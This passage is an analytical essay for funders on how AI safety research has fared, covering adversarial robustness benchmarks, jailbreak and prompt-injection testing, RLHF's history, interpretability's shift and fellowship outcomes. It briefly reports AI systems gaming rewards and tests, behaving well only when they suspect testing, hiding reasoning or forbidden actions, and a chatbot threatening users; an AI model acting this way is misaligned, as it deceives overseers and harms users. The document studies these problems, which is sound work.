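The best score rose by about 22 points between 2018 and 2020, but by only 8 in the next four years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) reports that the 2024 model, from Bartoldson and colleagues, still ranked first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists another model as the most robust, at 75.28%, but RobustBench ranks it second because a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%. All 98 CIFAR-10 defences in Bunzel's main comparison date from 2018 to 2024, which suggests that most researchers have moved on without solving the problem.

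Bunzel also calculated how much the defences reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. The best undefended classifier labels 99.5% of these pictures correctly, while the 98 defended ones average 87.5%. Part of this gap arises because many defended classifiers use weaker network designs. The gap shrinks from 12 points to about 7.6 when they are compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. A company that rarely faces attackers might reasonably reject even the smaller loss.

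Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data to predict what more computing power would achieve. They expect robust accuracy to level off near 90%. In a small study, people also scored only about 90%, because some permitted changes alter an image so much that a horse, for example, no longer looks like one. The test therefore counts some reasonable answers as mistakes, but that does not explain the gap between 74% and 90%. Matching human accuracy with existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

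This test has kept the same pictures and the same usual limit of 8 since 2018. It resembles chess in this respect, unlike the speech tests, which DARPA replaced with harder ones every few years. Some of the later gains came from generating millions more pictures of the same ten kinds of object. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues warned against focusing too heavily on any one simplification. They pointed out that malware has to get past a detector but doesn't have to look almost identical to a harmless program.

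### Why many published defences failed

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explain that measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because testers count a picture as safe if their attacks fail to find a harmful change, and a better attack might find one.

Researchers could easily overestimate how well their defences worked. An attack program has to calculate which way to change each number in the input, and some defences made that hard to calculate even though harmful changes were still possible. The attack then failed, and the defence received an excellent score. The people who invented a defence usually tested it too, and they had little reason to spend months trying to break it.

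In 2020 researchers introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *RobustBench*, the paper that describes the ranking, reports that AutoAttack lowered almost all of the published figures. One defence from a leading conference in 2019 now scores 0.28%, and another from 2020 scores 0.26%, hardly better than no defence. A fixed set of attacks can also mislead, because a defence may happen to resist those attacks but not others. One 2021 defence scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record at the time, but a further attack cut that to 64.20%.

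Researchers can now catch some of these errors automatically. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested a check on 12 setups known to mislead attack programs, and the check detected 11. But a clear score was supposed to be this problem's great advantage, and many of the scores were wrong for years. A funder who chooses a tractable problem because progress is easy to measure may also have to pay someone to check the measurements.

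By 2025 some of the field's leading researchers were pessimistic about it. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded that progress had been slow even on "toy" problems such as CIFAR-10, and that poor testing had often held it back. They thought the newer problems with language models were less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work might produce no meaningful progress. The 2026 version has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Their co-author Nicholas Carlini had also worked on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. These researchers' verdict deserves weight because they had professional reasons to think well of the field.

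### What carried over to language models

Adversarial robustness research contributed to alignment most easily through its people. Five of the eight people behind RobustBench also helped write JailbreakBench, a 2024 test of whether language models follow their safety rules under attack. Two of the four people who wrote the pessimistic 2025 paper now work at Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, which funded robustness research, also shifted its focus. Its 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research* uses "adversarial machine learning" to mean exercises that expose the weaknesses of language models.

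The grants are probably only partly responsible for this. Madry, Kolter and Song were already established, and much of machine learning turned to language models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so robustness researchers would probably have followed without a grant. The early-career awards are more likely to have changed what their recipients worked on. Attacks on today's language models are still a near-term problem, because people can usually see when a safeguard has failed. Studying them brings researchers closer to the systems that alignment is about, but not necessarily to the problem of judging work that people can't check.

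Standards of evaluation carried over in part. Good researchers now expect a defence to be tested against attacks designed specifically for it, which they learned from failed defences of image classifiers. The scoring has been much harder to transfer. With CIFAR-10 anyone could check whether a label was right, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so testers often use another language model to judge each answer. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer could build the same judge into the defence, block every answer it flags and get a perfect score, even if the judge misses many harmful answers. A model can also look safe by refusing every request.

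Language also has no natural equivalent of the limit of 8, since any text might cause a failure. People still find the strongest attacks by hand, so a standard program doesn't reliably find the worst case. And companies often update their models without announcing it, which prevents other researchers from repeating a test.

Prompt injection is easier to score in one respect, because a tester can check whether an AI agent took a forbidden action, such as sending an email. AgentDojo, a simulated environment from 2024, allows this kind of test. Rando and colleagues consider such tests more rigorous, though adding new tasks takes a lot of work. Edoardo Debenedetti, who led AgentDojo, had previously worked on RobustBench.

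The defences have carried over least well. Developers train language models on attacks, as they do classifiers, but without a defined set *S* they mostly use attacks they already know about. Some image defences came with a mathematical guarantee for changes below a certain size. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most language model defences have no such guarantee, and that formal methods of checking networks still work only on small networks. It also counts more than 400 papers on attacks between 2023 and 2025, and more than 200 on defences. According to Rando and colleagues, most language models can still produce harmful output when attacked.

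Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, tried to use adversarial training for alignment more directly. In a summary recorded by BlueDot Narrated, Redwood's researchers say they trained a filter to reject story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. They chose this task because they thought it resembled work that engineers might later do to prevent an AI takeover. Training made the filter more robust against three kinds of attacker without making it worse at its ordinary task. The researchers later added that their tone had been "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". The method transferred, but not nearly well enough for a task where one failure would be a catastrophe.

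Rando and colleagues consider the reply that researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. They accept that studying real weaknesses is valuable, but for scientific progress they recommend narrow, formal problems, and they see little hope of solving the broad problem if researchers can't solve narrow ones. That conclusion may be too strong, because a company can make harm much rarer by combining several imperfect safeguards, without solving any formal problem. Rando and colleagues agree that this approach has protected users, but they worry that outsiders will struggle to test it because the systems are complicated and their details are secret.

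Salvatore and colleagues suggest another use for adversarial examples, as a "warmup problem" for misalignment. They studied all the images, including meaningless ones, that a network confidently classifies as a cat. A CIFAR-10 image can vary along 3,072 dimensions. The images that an ordinary network classifies as cats vary along about 3,060 of them, while real photographs of cats vary along only about 20. Almost any image is therefore close to one that the network would classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, those whose categories had fewer dimensions were more robust, but even the best were far from human perception.

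This correlation does not prove that reducing the dimensions would make a network robust. But it does give a precise form to the general worry in alignment that a system could agree with people on every example they check and disagree about almost everything else. Salvatore and colleagues add that human values may be harder to learn correctly than the concept of a cat. If so, research on adversarial examples has given alignment researchers a useful warning but not yet a solution.

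### Safety benchmarks that tracked general ability

A funder also needs to know whether safety research contributed to a better score on a safety test. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this for dozens of models. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. Hendrycks, who had led *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, was a co-author.

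For language models, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They put the scores on a common scale and combined them into a single capability score for each model, choosing the weights that captured the most variation between models (about 71%). They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

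Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5 on a safety test. Two models differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.9, or 90%. A figure near 100% means that a developer could expect a better safety score just from building a more capable model. In the results below, a higher safety score always means a safer model:

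| What the benchmark tested | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Questions on long texts, for research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 62.1% to 78.7% |
| Knowing how likely an answer is to be right | 20.1% |
| Keeping to safety rules under attack | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
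| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks mostly tracked general capability, including some tests of robustness but not others. The correlation with capability was 97.9% for one fixed collection of photographs that are difficult for classifiers, but −41.8% for attacks that a program computes afresh against each classifier. Despite its disappointments, work on adversarial examples was therefore aimed at a problem that greater capability did not automatically fix.

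A safety problem with a high correlation may shrink without special funding, but it can still be important. Ren and colleagues also warned that a low correlation is little evidence of a benchmark's quality. They called alignment theory a counterproductive guide to safety research, but their data can't establish that, because the correlations come from models whose answers people could still check and much of the theory is about what happens when people can't.

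Their remarks on incentives are more persuasive. Researchers may describe capabilities work as safety work to attract grants, and companies may do the same for publicity. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone introducing a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Funders could easily require this.

The models in that study are now old, and some of the correlations may have changed. Rando and colleagues have since accepted that newer models are harder to attack on average, but they think security in the worst case has barely improved. A rising score on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a robustness grant has worked. A funder would learn more by paying an independent team to attack the finished defence.

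## What work on human feedback and interpretability led to

Interpretability and training models on human feedback, two other lines of alignment research, turned out to be useful to companies that sell AI, while few companies would pay much for a classifier that resists tiny changes to photographs. Both lines of research began as accessible versions of a long-term concern, and commercial demand has since influenced their direction.

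In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Much of the earlier writing on AI safety concerned hypothetical superintelligent machines. The paper restated some of the same worries as faults that an ordinary cleaning robot might have. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might cover its own camera. It also can't ask its owner about every object on the floor, so it has to learn from occasional answers which objects are rubbish.

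Amodei and colleagues treated the last of these as a case of scalable oversight and suggested an experiment. A program learns a simple task, such as balancing a pole, but receives its reward in only 10% of attempts, and researchers check whether it learns nearly as fast as usual. Anyone with a computer could try this in 2016. However, the rewards in this experiment are rare but always correct, so it doesn't test the harder problem that the overseer may be wrong.

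Christiano made a general case for such work in the same year. He thought people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, without "any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". If so, researchers could already study roughly the kind of system that would need aligning. He disagreed with people who thought useful work had to wait until the form of powerful AI was known, and with those who thought aligning such a system was probably hopeless.

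His premise has held up well. Today's most capable models are still large neural networks, and developers train them with descendants of the methods he had in mind. Work on those methods was therefore more likely to apply to today's models than work on, say, the chess programs of the 1970s.

### How RLHF works

Christiano is best known for his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for tasks whose goal is hard to write down but whose results people can judge. For example, most people can choose the better of two explanations of the moon landing, even though nobody has a formula for a good one.

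Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text. They usually train it first on good answers written by people, a step called supervised learning. Then the model writes several answers to the same request, and people compare them.

The developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. They assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two scores:

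P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If the person chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and training changes the scores only slightly. If the person chose B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training raises B's score and lowers A's. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can predict fairly well which answers people would prefer, including answers nobody has seen.

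Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty as the model moves away from its earlier behaviour:

adjusted score = *r*(A) − β × ln(new probability of A / old probability of A)

If training has made answer A 20 times as likely as before and the developers set β to 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. This lowers A's score from 1.5 to 1.2. Without the penalty, the language model may drift towards strange text that the reward model overrates because people never compared text like it.

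### From a backflip to ChatGPT

In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough. In another experiment, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. This was a simple example of the long-term worry that overseers won't be able to see what a system is doing.

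OpenAI's researchers then applied the method to language. In 2019 they trained models to summarise articles, but the models mostly copied whole sentences. The researchers suspected that the people comparing the outputs were relying on quick rules of thumb that favoured copying. In 2020 another OpenAI team measured the effect of training a summariser harder and harder against a single reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk and generally a severe critic of the field, was pleased that the team had predicted this failure and measured it.

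In January 2022, OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions. If a user asked the original GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with a list of similar requests, because such lists appear on the web. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the models' attempts.

These labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion and had learned only to predict text. The smaller model had received both supervised training and RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show how much RLHF achieved by itself. It is more useful to compare versions of the same size. Labellers liked the version with RLHF best, followed by a version with supervised training, the original GPT-3 with some worked examples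 in the request, and the original GPT-3 without them.

Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, has suggested that the small model did so well partly because OpenAI had trained it to please these particular labellers. OpenAI had partly checked this by asking contractors who had supplied no training data, and their preferences were similar. But these contractors were judging the kinds of request that InstructGPT had been trained on.

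RLHF also took little computing power. Training the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the compute that had gone into GPT-3. A company could therefore please its customers more by adding some human feedback than by building a model many times larger, which made RLHF appealing even to companies with no interest in alignment.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. It combined techniques from InstructGPT with code from WebGPT, an OpenAI project that had trained a language model to search the web. Within months, Google, Microsoft and many start-ups were racing to release their own chatbots.

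### Ngo's case against pragmatic alignment work

Richard Ngo, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers did a great deal to bring about this race. He calls their approach "pragmatic alignment" and says they accepted almost any argument that a project would improve the odds of AGI going well, and seldom challenged people who misused such arguments.

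By about 2018, researchers had made three similar theoretical proposals for overseeing systems more capable than their overseers. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which builds a stronger overseer out of many copies of a weaker one. Geoffrey Irving proposed debate, and Leike proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. All three researchers justified RLHF as a first step towards these methods.

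Ngo thinks the engineering at the time had little to do with the theory. For example, Christiano had argued that amplification could be safe because it relied on imitating people. The papers nevertheless added RLHF, which rewards a model for going beyond imitation, because it performed better. In Ngo's view, a far-sighted company that cared only about making AI more capable would have done much the same work.

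Safety arguments also supported building larger models. In 2019 Amodei, then at OpenAI, told the journalist Karen Hao that the company wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving recalled that OpenAI's models had struggled to follow instructions until the researchers decided to make them stronger. The safety argument for WebGPT was that a model able to look things up would be more honest. In a comment on Ngo's post, someone then on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team says that this was obviously a poor argument and that he said so at the time.

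The same pattern appeared at two other companies. Irving moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model, Gopher, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, whose first paper described building a general-purpose language assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo finds this absurd because Anthropic had to create the assistant before there was anything to align.

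He says the step that was supposed to follow RLHF more or less never happened. Instead, Anthropic had AI systems do more of the checking, beginning with a method in which a model judges answers according to written principles.

This part of the history is persuasive but a little too bleak, because the longer-term aims did continue, though on a much smaller scale than the products. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in computer code, and people who used it to review ChatGPT's code usually did better than people without it. This is a modest form of the assisted oversight that Leike had proposed. Research on debate has also continued. Irving now works at UK AISI, which plans to pay complexity theorists to continue his theoretical agenda. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to do alignment theory at a non-profit organisation.

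### Whether chatbots would have come anyway

Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. His main objection is that people who set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities did the opposite, and that nobody held them to account. Even this claim depends on what would have happened without RLHF, which sped up AI only if chatbots would otherwise have arrived later or worked much worse.

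In his own retrospective, Christiano estimates that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good conversations. Ngo quotes this passage and replies by citing a comparison of models with 1.3 billion and 175 billion parameters, which he takes to show that a small model with RLHF beat a huge one with supervised training. But the larger model was the original GPT-3, which lacked that supervised training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two methods. The ranking of models of the same size is better evidence for Ngo's view, since it puts RLHF ahead of supervised learning.

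Ngo also mentions the first chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, which threatened users and told them it loved them in early 2023. He says Microsoft had not trained it with RLHF. Microsoft published little about how it made the chatbot, so the example is weak evidence.

Work at other companies supports Christiano's view. In 2021 researchers at Google showed that supervised learning alone could train a language model called FLAN to follow instructions that were not in its training data. Google had also trained a conversational model, LaMDA, without reinforcement learning, but had not released it widely. A popular chatbot would therefore probably have appeared within a few years even without alignment researchers, though it might have been ruder and less useful. One commenter on Ngo's post guesses that people concerned about AI safety brought progress forward by two to four years at most,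 but nobody has a good way to check this.

People disagree partly because they are asking about different decisions. Suppose three laboratories can each build a chatbot this year, and a fourth will manage it in three years. The public still gets a chatbot this year if one of the three holds back, but waits three years if all of them do. Each can correctly say that holding back alone would not delay the chatbot, even though together they have brought it forward by three years. Ngo argues that this is roughly what happened, because the rivals whom alignment researchers expected to go ahead without them were often other alignment researchers.

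Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had a working version of its own chatbot, Claude, and chose not to release it. That decision was a small test of the first case. It may have delayed the race by a few months, and Anthropic lost the chance to be first.

Christiano also defends the work by warning of an "overhang". If developers hold back one ingredient of progress while the others improve, they may later catch up in a sudden jump that leaves no time to react. On this view, it was better for people to discover early what language models could do. Ngo replies that safety researchers used the same argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, always assuming that something else, such as the supply of computer chips, would slow progress later.

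A commenter supports the overhang argument by pointing out that it was never about dates. If AI reaches a dangerous level in 2028 instead of 2032, fewer chips will exist at that point, so the next step may take longer, and researchers get more months to study nearly dangerous systems. This is logically sound, but it assumes that earlier success doesn't bring in much more money for chips. ChatGPT brought in enormously more, so the overhang argument now looks like the weakest part of the defence.

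The case for RLHF as research is better. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied to Ngo that researchers shouldn't skip simple methods. RLHF gave later methods a baseline to compare against. Without it, if debate had seemed to work, researchers couldn't have told whether the arguments between AI systems had helped or whether the human judgements, which RLHF also uses, were enough on their own.

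Marks also says that any real progress on alignment will help to sell AI, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are failures of alignment. He thinks the present situation could be much worse. Models as capable as today's could do much more damage if they tended to act harmfully. They could also reason in ways that people can't read, or be useless for tasks with no checkable answer, such as investigating another model's behaviour.

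The first of these benefits, readable reasoning, probably owes something to alignment work. It depends more on the use of language models than on RLHF, and Christiano and others had argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning from scratch. Ngo doubts that this was their real motive, because they soon added reinforcement learning to their language models.

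Another reply to Marks distinguishes problems that companies can easily see from those they can't. A company will eventually fix an assistant that insults customers, with or without help from people who worry about AGI. If those people fix it early, the next generation of models arrives sooner, which leaves less time to work on problems that nobody can see yet. Someone objected that the time is not simply lost, because a fault can be obvious enough for a company to fix without being alarming enough for governments to halt development until researchers solve it. Both points seem right. Since companies have their own reasons to pay for work on faults that annoy customers, a funder should expect to make less difference by supporting it.

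Alignment researchers fairly clearly sped up the arrival of useful chatbots, but it is unclear by how much, and the net effect on safety is unknown. If work on a near-term problem is supposed to prepare people for a harder one before it arrives, success in that work should not also bring the harder problem much closer. The hookworm campaign carried no such risk, because treating children did not make the southern states' need for health departments more urgent.

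### The original aim of interpretability

Interpretability looked less likely to speed up AI, because explaining a model doesn't in itself make it more capable. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the task to working out a program's source code from its machine code. They hoped that reverse-engineering models might even reveal the safety problems of future models before anyone built them.

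Elhage and colleagues began with a much easier problem than understanding GPT-3, which has 96 layers that each process the text a little further. They studied models with no more than two layers and left out a major component of the usual design. In the two-layer models they found "induction heads", which continue a pattern that has appeared earlier in the text. Suppose "Marta Kowalski" appears in an article, and "Marta" appears again later. A part of the first layer marks each word with the word before it, so "Kowalski" is marked with "Marta". A part of the second layer then finds the word with that mark and makes "Kowalski" more likely to come next. A one-layer model can't do this, because the second step needs the result of the first.

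Interpretability researchers could therefore completely explain a small piece of behaviour, and they later found induction heads in much larger models too. But they struggled to explain larger models as a whole. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in each neuron. Researchers responded by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixture into single concepts.

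### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change direction

In early 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful requests from a language model's internal activity, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. A linear probe, which learns a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model, did better than a detector built from the autoencoder's concepts.

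That December the team announced a wider change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) say they have moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for AGI going well. They choose problems where their skills give them an advantage and measure progress on tasks with a testable result.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team and helped write the 2021 paper, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One of the examples that influenced him came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour. The model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so it might have behaved well only because of the test. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with this suspicion and suppressed them, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. The researchers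 had learned something important about the model shortly before its release, without first having to explain how it worked.

Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks, and now concentrates on research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says that full understanding has proved difficult, but also gives other reasons for the change.

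People may lose the ability to monitor models by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This weakens one of the benefits Marks listed in his reply to Ngo. Lindsey also points to real incidents in which AI systems attacked other people's computers or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and they may not be able to learn this from its outputs.

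*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool built from two copies of a language model. One copy learns to turn a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other learns to recover the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate recovery, so the description has to contain information about what was going on inside the model. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

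The tool doesn't reveal how the model reached that belief. Its training also doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Some of the monitors on Anthropic's products are now based on tools of this kind, though Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

### Drift, correction or lack of time

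A change of aim can be a justified correction, as it was when cancer researchers turned from viruses to the genes of ordinary cells. DeepMind had a similar reason to change its aim when a test showed that sparse autoencoders, a leading method, did worse than a simple method on a useful task. But the test covered only one method, so it did not show that neural networks can't be explained.

More recent evidence even favours the old aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition. He could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image classifier the field had relied on for years. After he made ordinary improvements to the network's design, without changing its size or training data, he could easily interpret at least 99%. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even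 in models with trillions of parameters, and should study them directly instead of training another network to untangle them.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from knowing how billions of them combine to produce a decision. Still, Cammarata, one of the field's early researchers, became more hopeful about full explanation just as the field's best-known teams were moving away from it. He published the essay about two months before Lindsey announced Anthropic's change of priorities.

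Lack of time explains the change better than any discovery that the old aim was mistaken. Suppose a full explanation would take eight years and has a 40% chance of success. If there is a 75% chance that dangerous AI systems arrive before then, the chance of having the explanation in time is 10%, assuming the two are independent. A tool that will probably catch some bad behaviour next year then looks like the better choice, even to someone who values a full explanation far more. If dangerous systems are 20 years away, the chance of having the explanation in time is still 40%, and the long project becomes much more attractive.

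This reasoning is legitimate, but it can also be convenient. Nearer goals are easier to finish and to show to managers, so Wentworth's streetlight effect may be at work too. A long delay in AI progress would help tell these motives apart. It should make the teams take up full explanation again if they changed direction because time was short, but it will make little difference if their managers and customers have simply come to expect quick results.

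Both teams still study the inside of models, many of the same people are involved, and the newer tools use some ideas from the earlier work. Elhage and colleagues described the "residual stream", a running list of numbers that each layer of a model reads and adds to, as the channel through which the layers communicate. Anthropic's new tool turns numbers from this channel into words. It also uses the basic design of an autoencoder, which compresses information into a simpler form and checks how well it can be restored.

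Part of the agenda has survived too. Lindsey says the team will continue basic research on how models think and on how training shapes their behaviour in new situations. In late 2025 OpenAI researchers trained small language models with most connections between neurons set to zero, and could then trace how the models did simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. The goal of full explanation still has supporters, but it is no longer the main purpose of two of the largest teams.

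### How commercial value changes the strategy

A tractable problem with commercial value attracts far more people and money than a patron could provide. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, mainly to gain some influence over its approach to safety and governance. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and much more after ChatGPT. More people learned to train and study language models, which built capacity, and alignment researchers now use better models and tools than any foundation would have built for them.

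The same growth leaves the original funder with much less influence. If a foundation provides $3 million of a field's $4 million, researchers have to take its aims seriously. If companies then add $300 million, the foundation's share falls to about 1%, and most researchers will work on what the companies need.

The companies' needs may overlap with the patron's for a long time. In a 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei points out that businesses avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. Better explanations would open these markets and make AI safer. A bank might be satisfied with a tool that correctly explains 999 of every 1,000 loan decisions, but that tool could be useless against a model that deliberately hides its aims in the one case where hiding them matters. Once the bank is satisfied, the company can sell its product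 and has less reason to improve the tool.

Commercial value can also stop methods from spreading. Marks says in his exchange with Ngo that he publishes less of his research than he used to. Some of the unpublished work is routine or would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some would also make other companies' models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to persuade colleagues who want to win the commercial race or who fear speeding up competitors. DARPA got speech researchers to share their recordings and results, and a patron of alignment research could likewise make publication a condition of its grants, but it couldn't require a company to publish work the company pays for itself.

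Researchers who stay away from commercially useful work get little credit for it. Jan Kulveit belongs to a research group in Prague that studies systems of many AI agents. He told Ngo that in early 2023 the group had discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down their reasoning. It chose not to publish these ideas and kept working on theory. It then had trouble keeping people and raising money, though its funding has improved since the start of 2026. Kulveit thinks the group might have grown faster and become better known if it had pursued those ideas.

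## Where people trained on near-term AI safety went

Kulveit's group had trouble keeping people. AI safety fellowships and courses are an obvious place for groups working on longer-term problems to recruit. If near-term research is good training for harder problems, some of the people who started in it should have moved on to those problems by now.

### What became of fellows and students

The earliest grants mostly went to people who already had research careers. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, gave about $7 million to 37 AI safety projects, many led by academics. A professor with a permanent job will probably still have it ten years later, so a follow-up of these grants would have to check whether the recipients changed research topics.

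Open Philanthropy's AI fellowships, which began in 2018, supported doctoral students in machine learning. Among the fellows, Dan Hendrycks later founded the Center for AI Safety, and Ethan Perez joined Anthropic to work on safety. But Noam Brown helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, and Aidan Gomez co-founded the AI company Cohere. We can't estimate a success rate from four well-known fellows. They were also promising researchers before the fellowship, which is presumably why Open Philanthropy chose them.

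Graduates of training programmes for newcomers are easier to track. MATS places new researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. In early to mid 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, roughly six months to two years after they had finished, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or AI control (which tries to limit the harm a misaligned system could do). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person was working on AI capabilities.

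MATS (2026) describes a later survey, from 2025, with 123 respondents. MATS gives no response rate and warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The share at AI safety organisations is 83–100% for each cohort in the table but "50–80%+" in the text, so the survey is not much use for measuring how many stayed. MATS says on its website that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security.

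In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, a third of them from MATS. He estimated that about 80% worked in AI safety and about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. He made the 80% estimate quickly, partly with AI tools, and without a formal definition of AI safety work. His data include only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field may be less likely to list it.

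The figure is much lower for an introductory course. For *2022 AI alignment course impact*, BlueDot Impact searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs of what its 342 students were doing. Only 18 were working on AI safety when offered a place, and 123 (36%) were doing so at the time of the study.

### Missing replies and people who would have come anyway

In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of the 72 respondents, or about 56 people, were working on alignment. If those 72 were 46% of the alumni, about 85 others did not reply. The share of all alumni working on alignment was then about 36% if none of those 85 were, 63% if half were, and 90% if all were. The lowest figure is unlikely, since Clay got about 80% without relying on replies, but his method probably missed some of the same people.

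Even a perfect count would not show how many people a programme had brought into the field. BlueDot's count rose from 18 to 123, but 85 of the additional 105 people had already said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety. BlueDot thinks the course helped them find useful roles sooner. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

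At about £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000. That is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 people, or £7,500 for each of the 20. Both amounts are small compared with a researcher's salary, so the course may well have been a good use of money.

MATS surveyed its alumni, and 78% of those who answered said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure includes people who said only "possibly", which is a weak claim. 30% said they would have come without any stipend, so many of them were already strongly motivated. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, points out that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers. He thinks the realistic alternative to MATS is for junior researchers to apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. He also says that an independent analysis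 would be better than an internal one.

Adding up the programmes' results would count some people more than once. In Clay's data, 139 of the 647 fellows had been through at least one other fellowship, and each programme could reasonably claim them as successes.

### Which problems they work on

All these figures count people as "in AI safety" whether they test chatbots for a government or develop a theory of goal-directed agents. A funder who hopes that training people on near-term problems will help with harder ones needs to know how many do the second kind of work.

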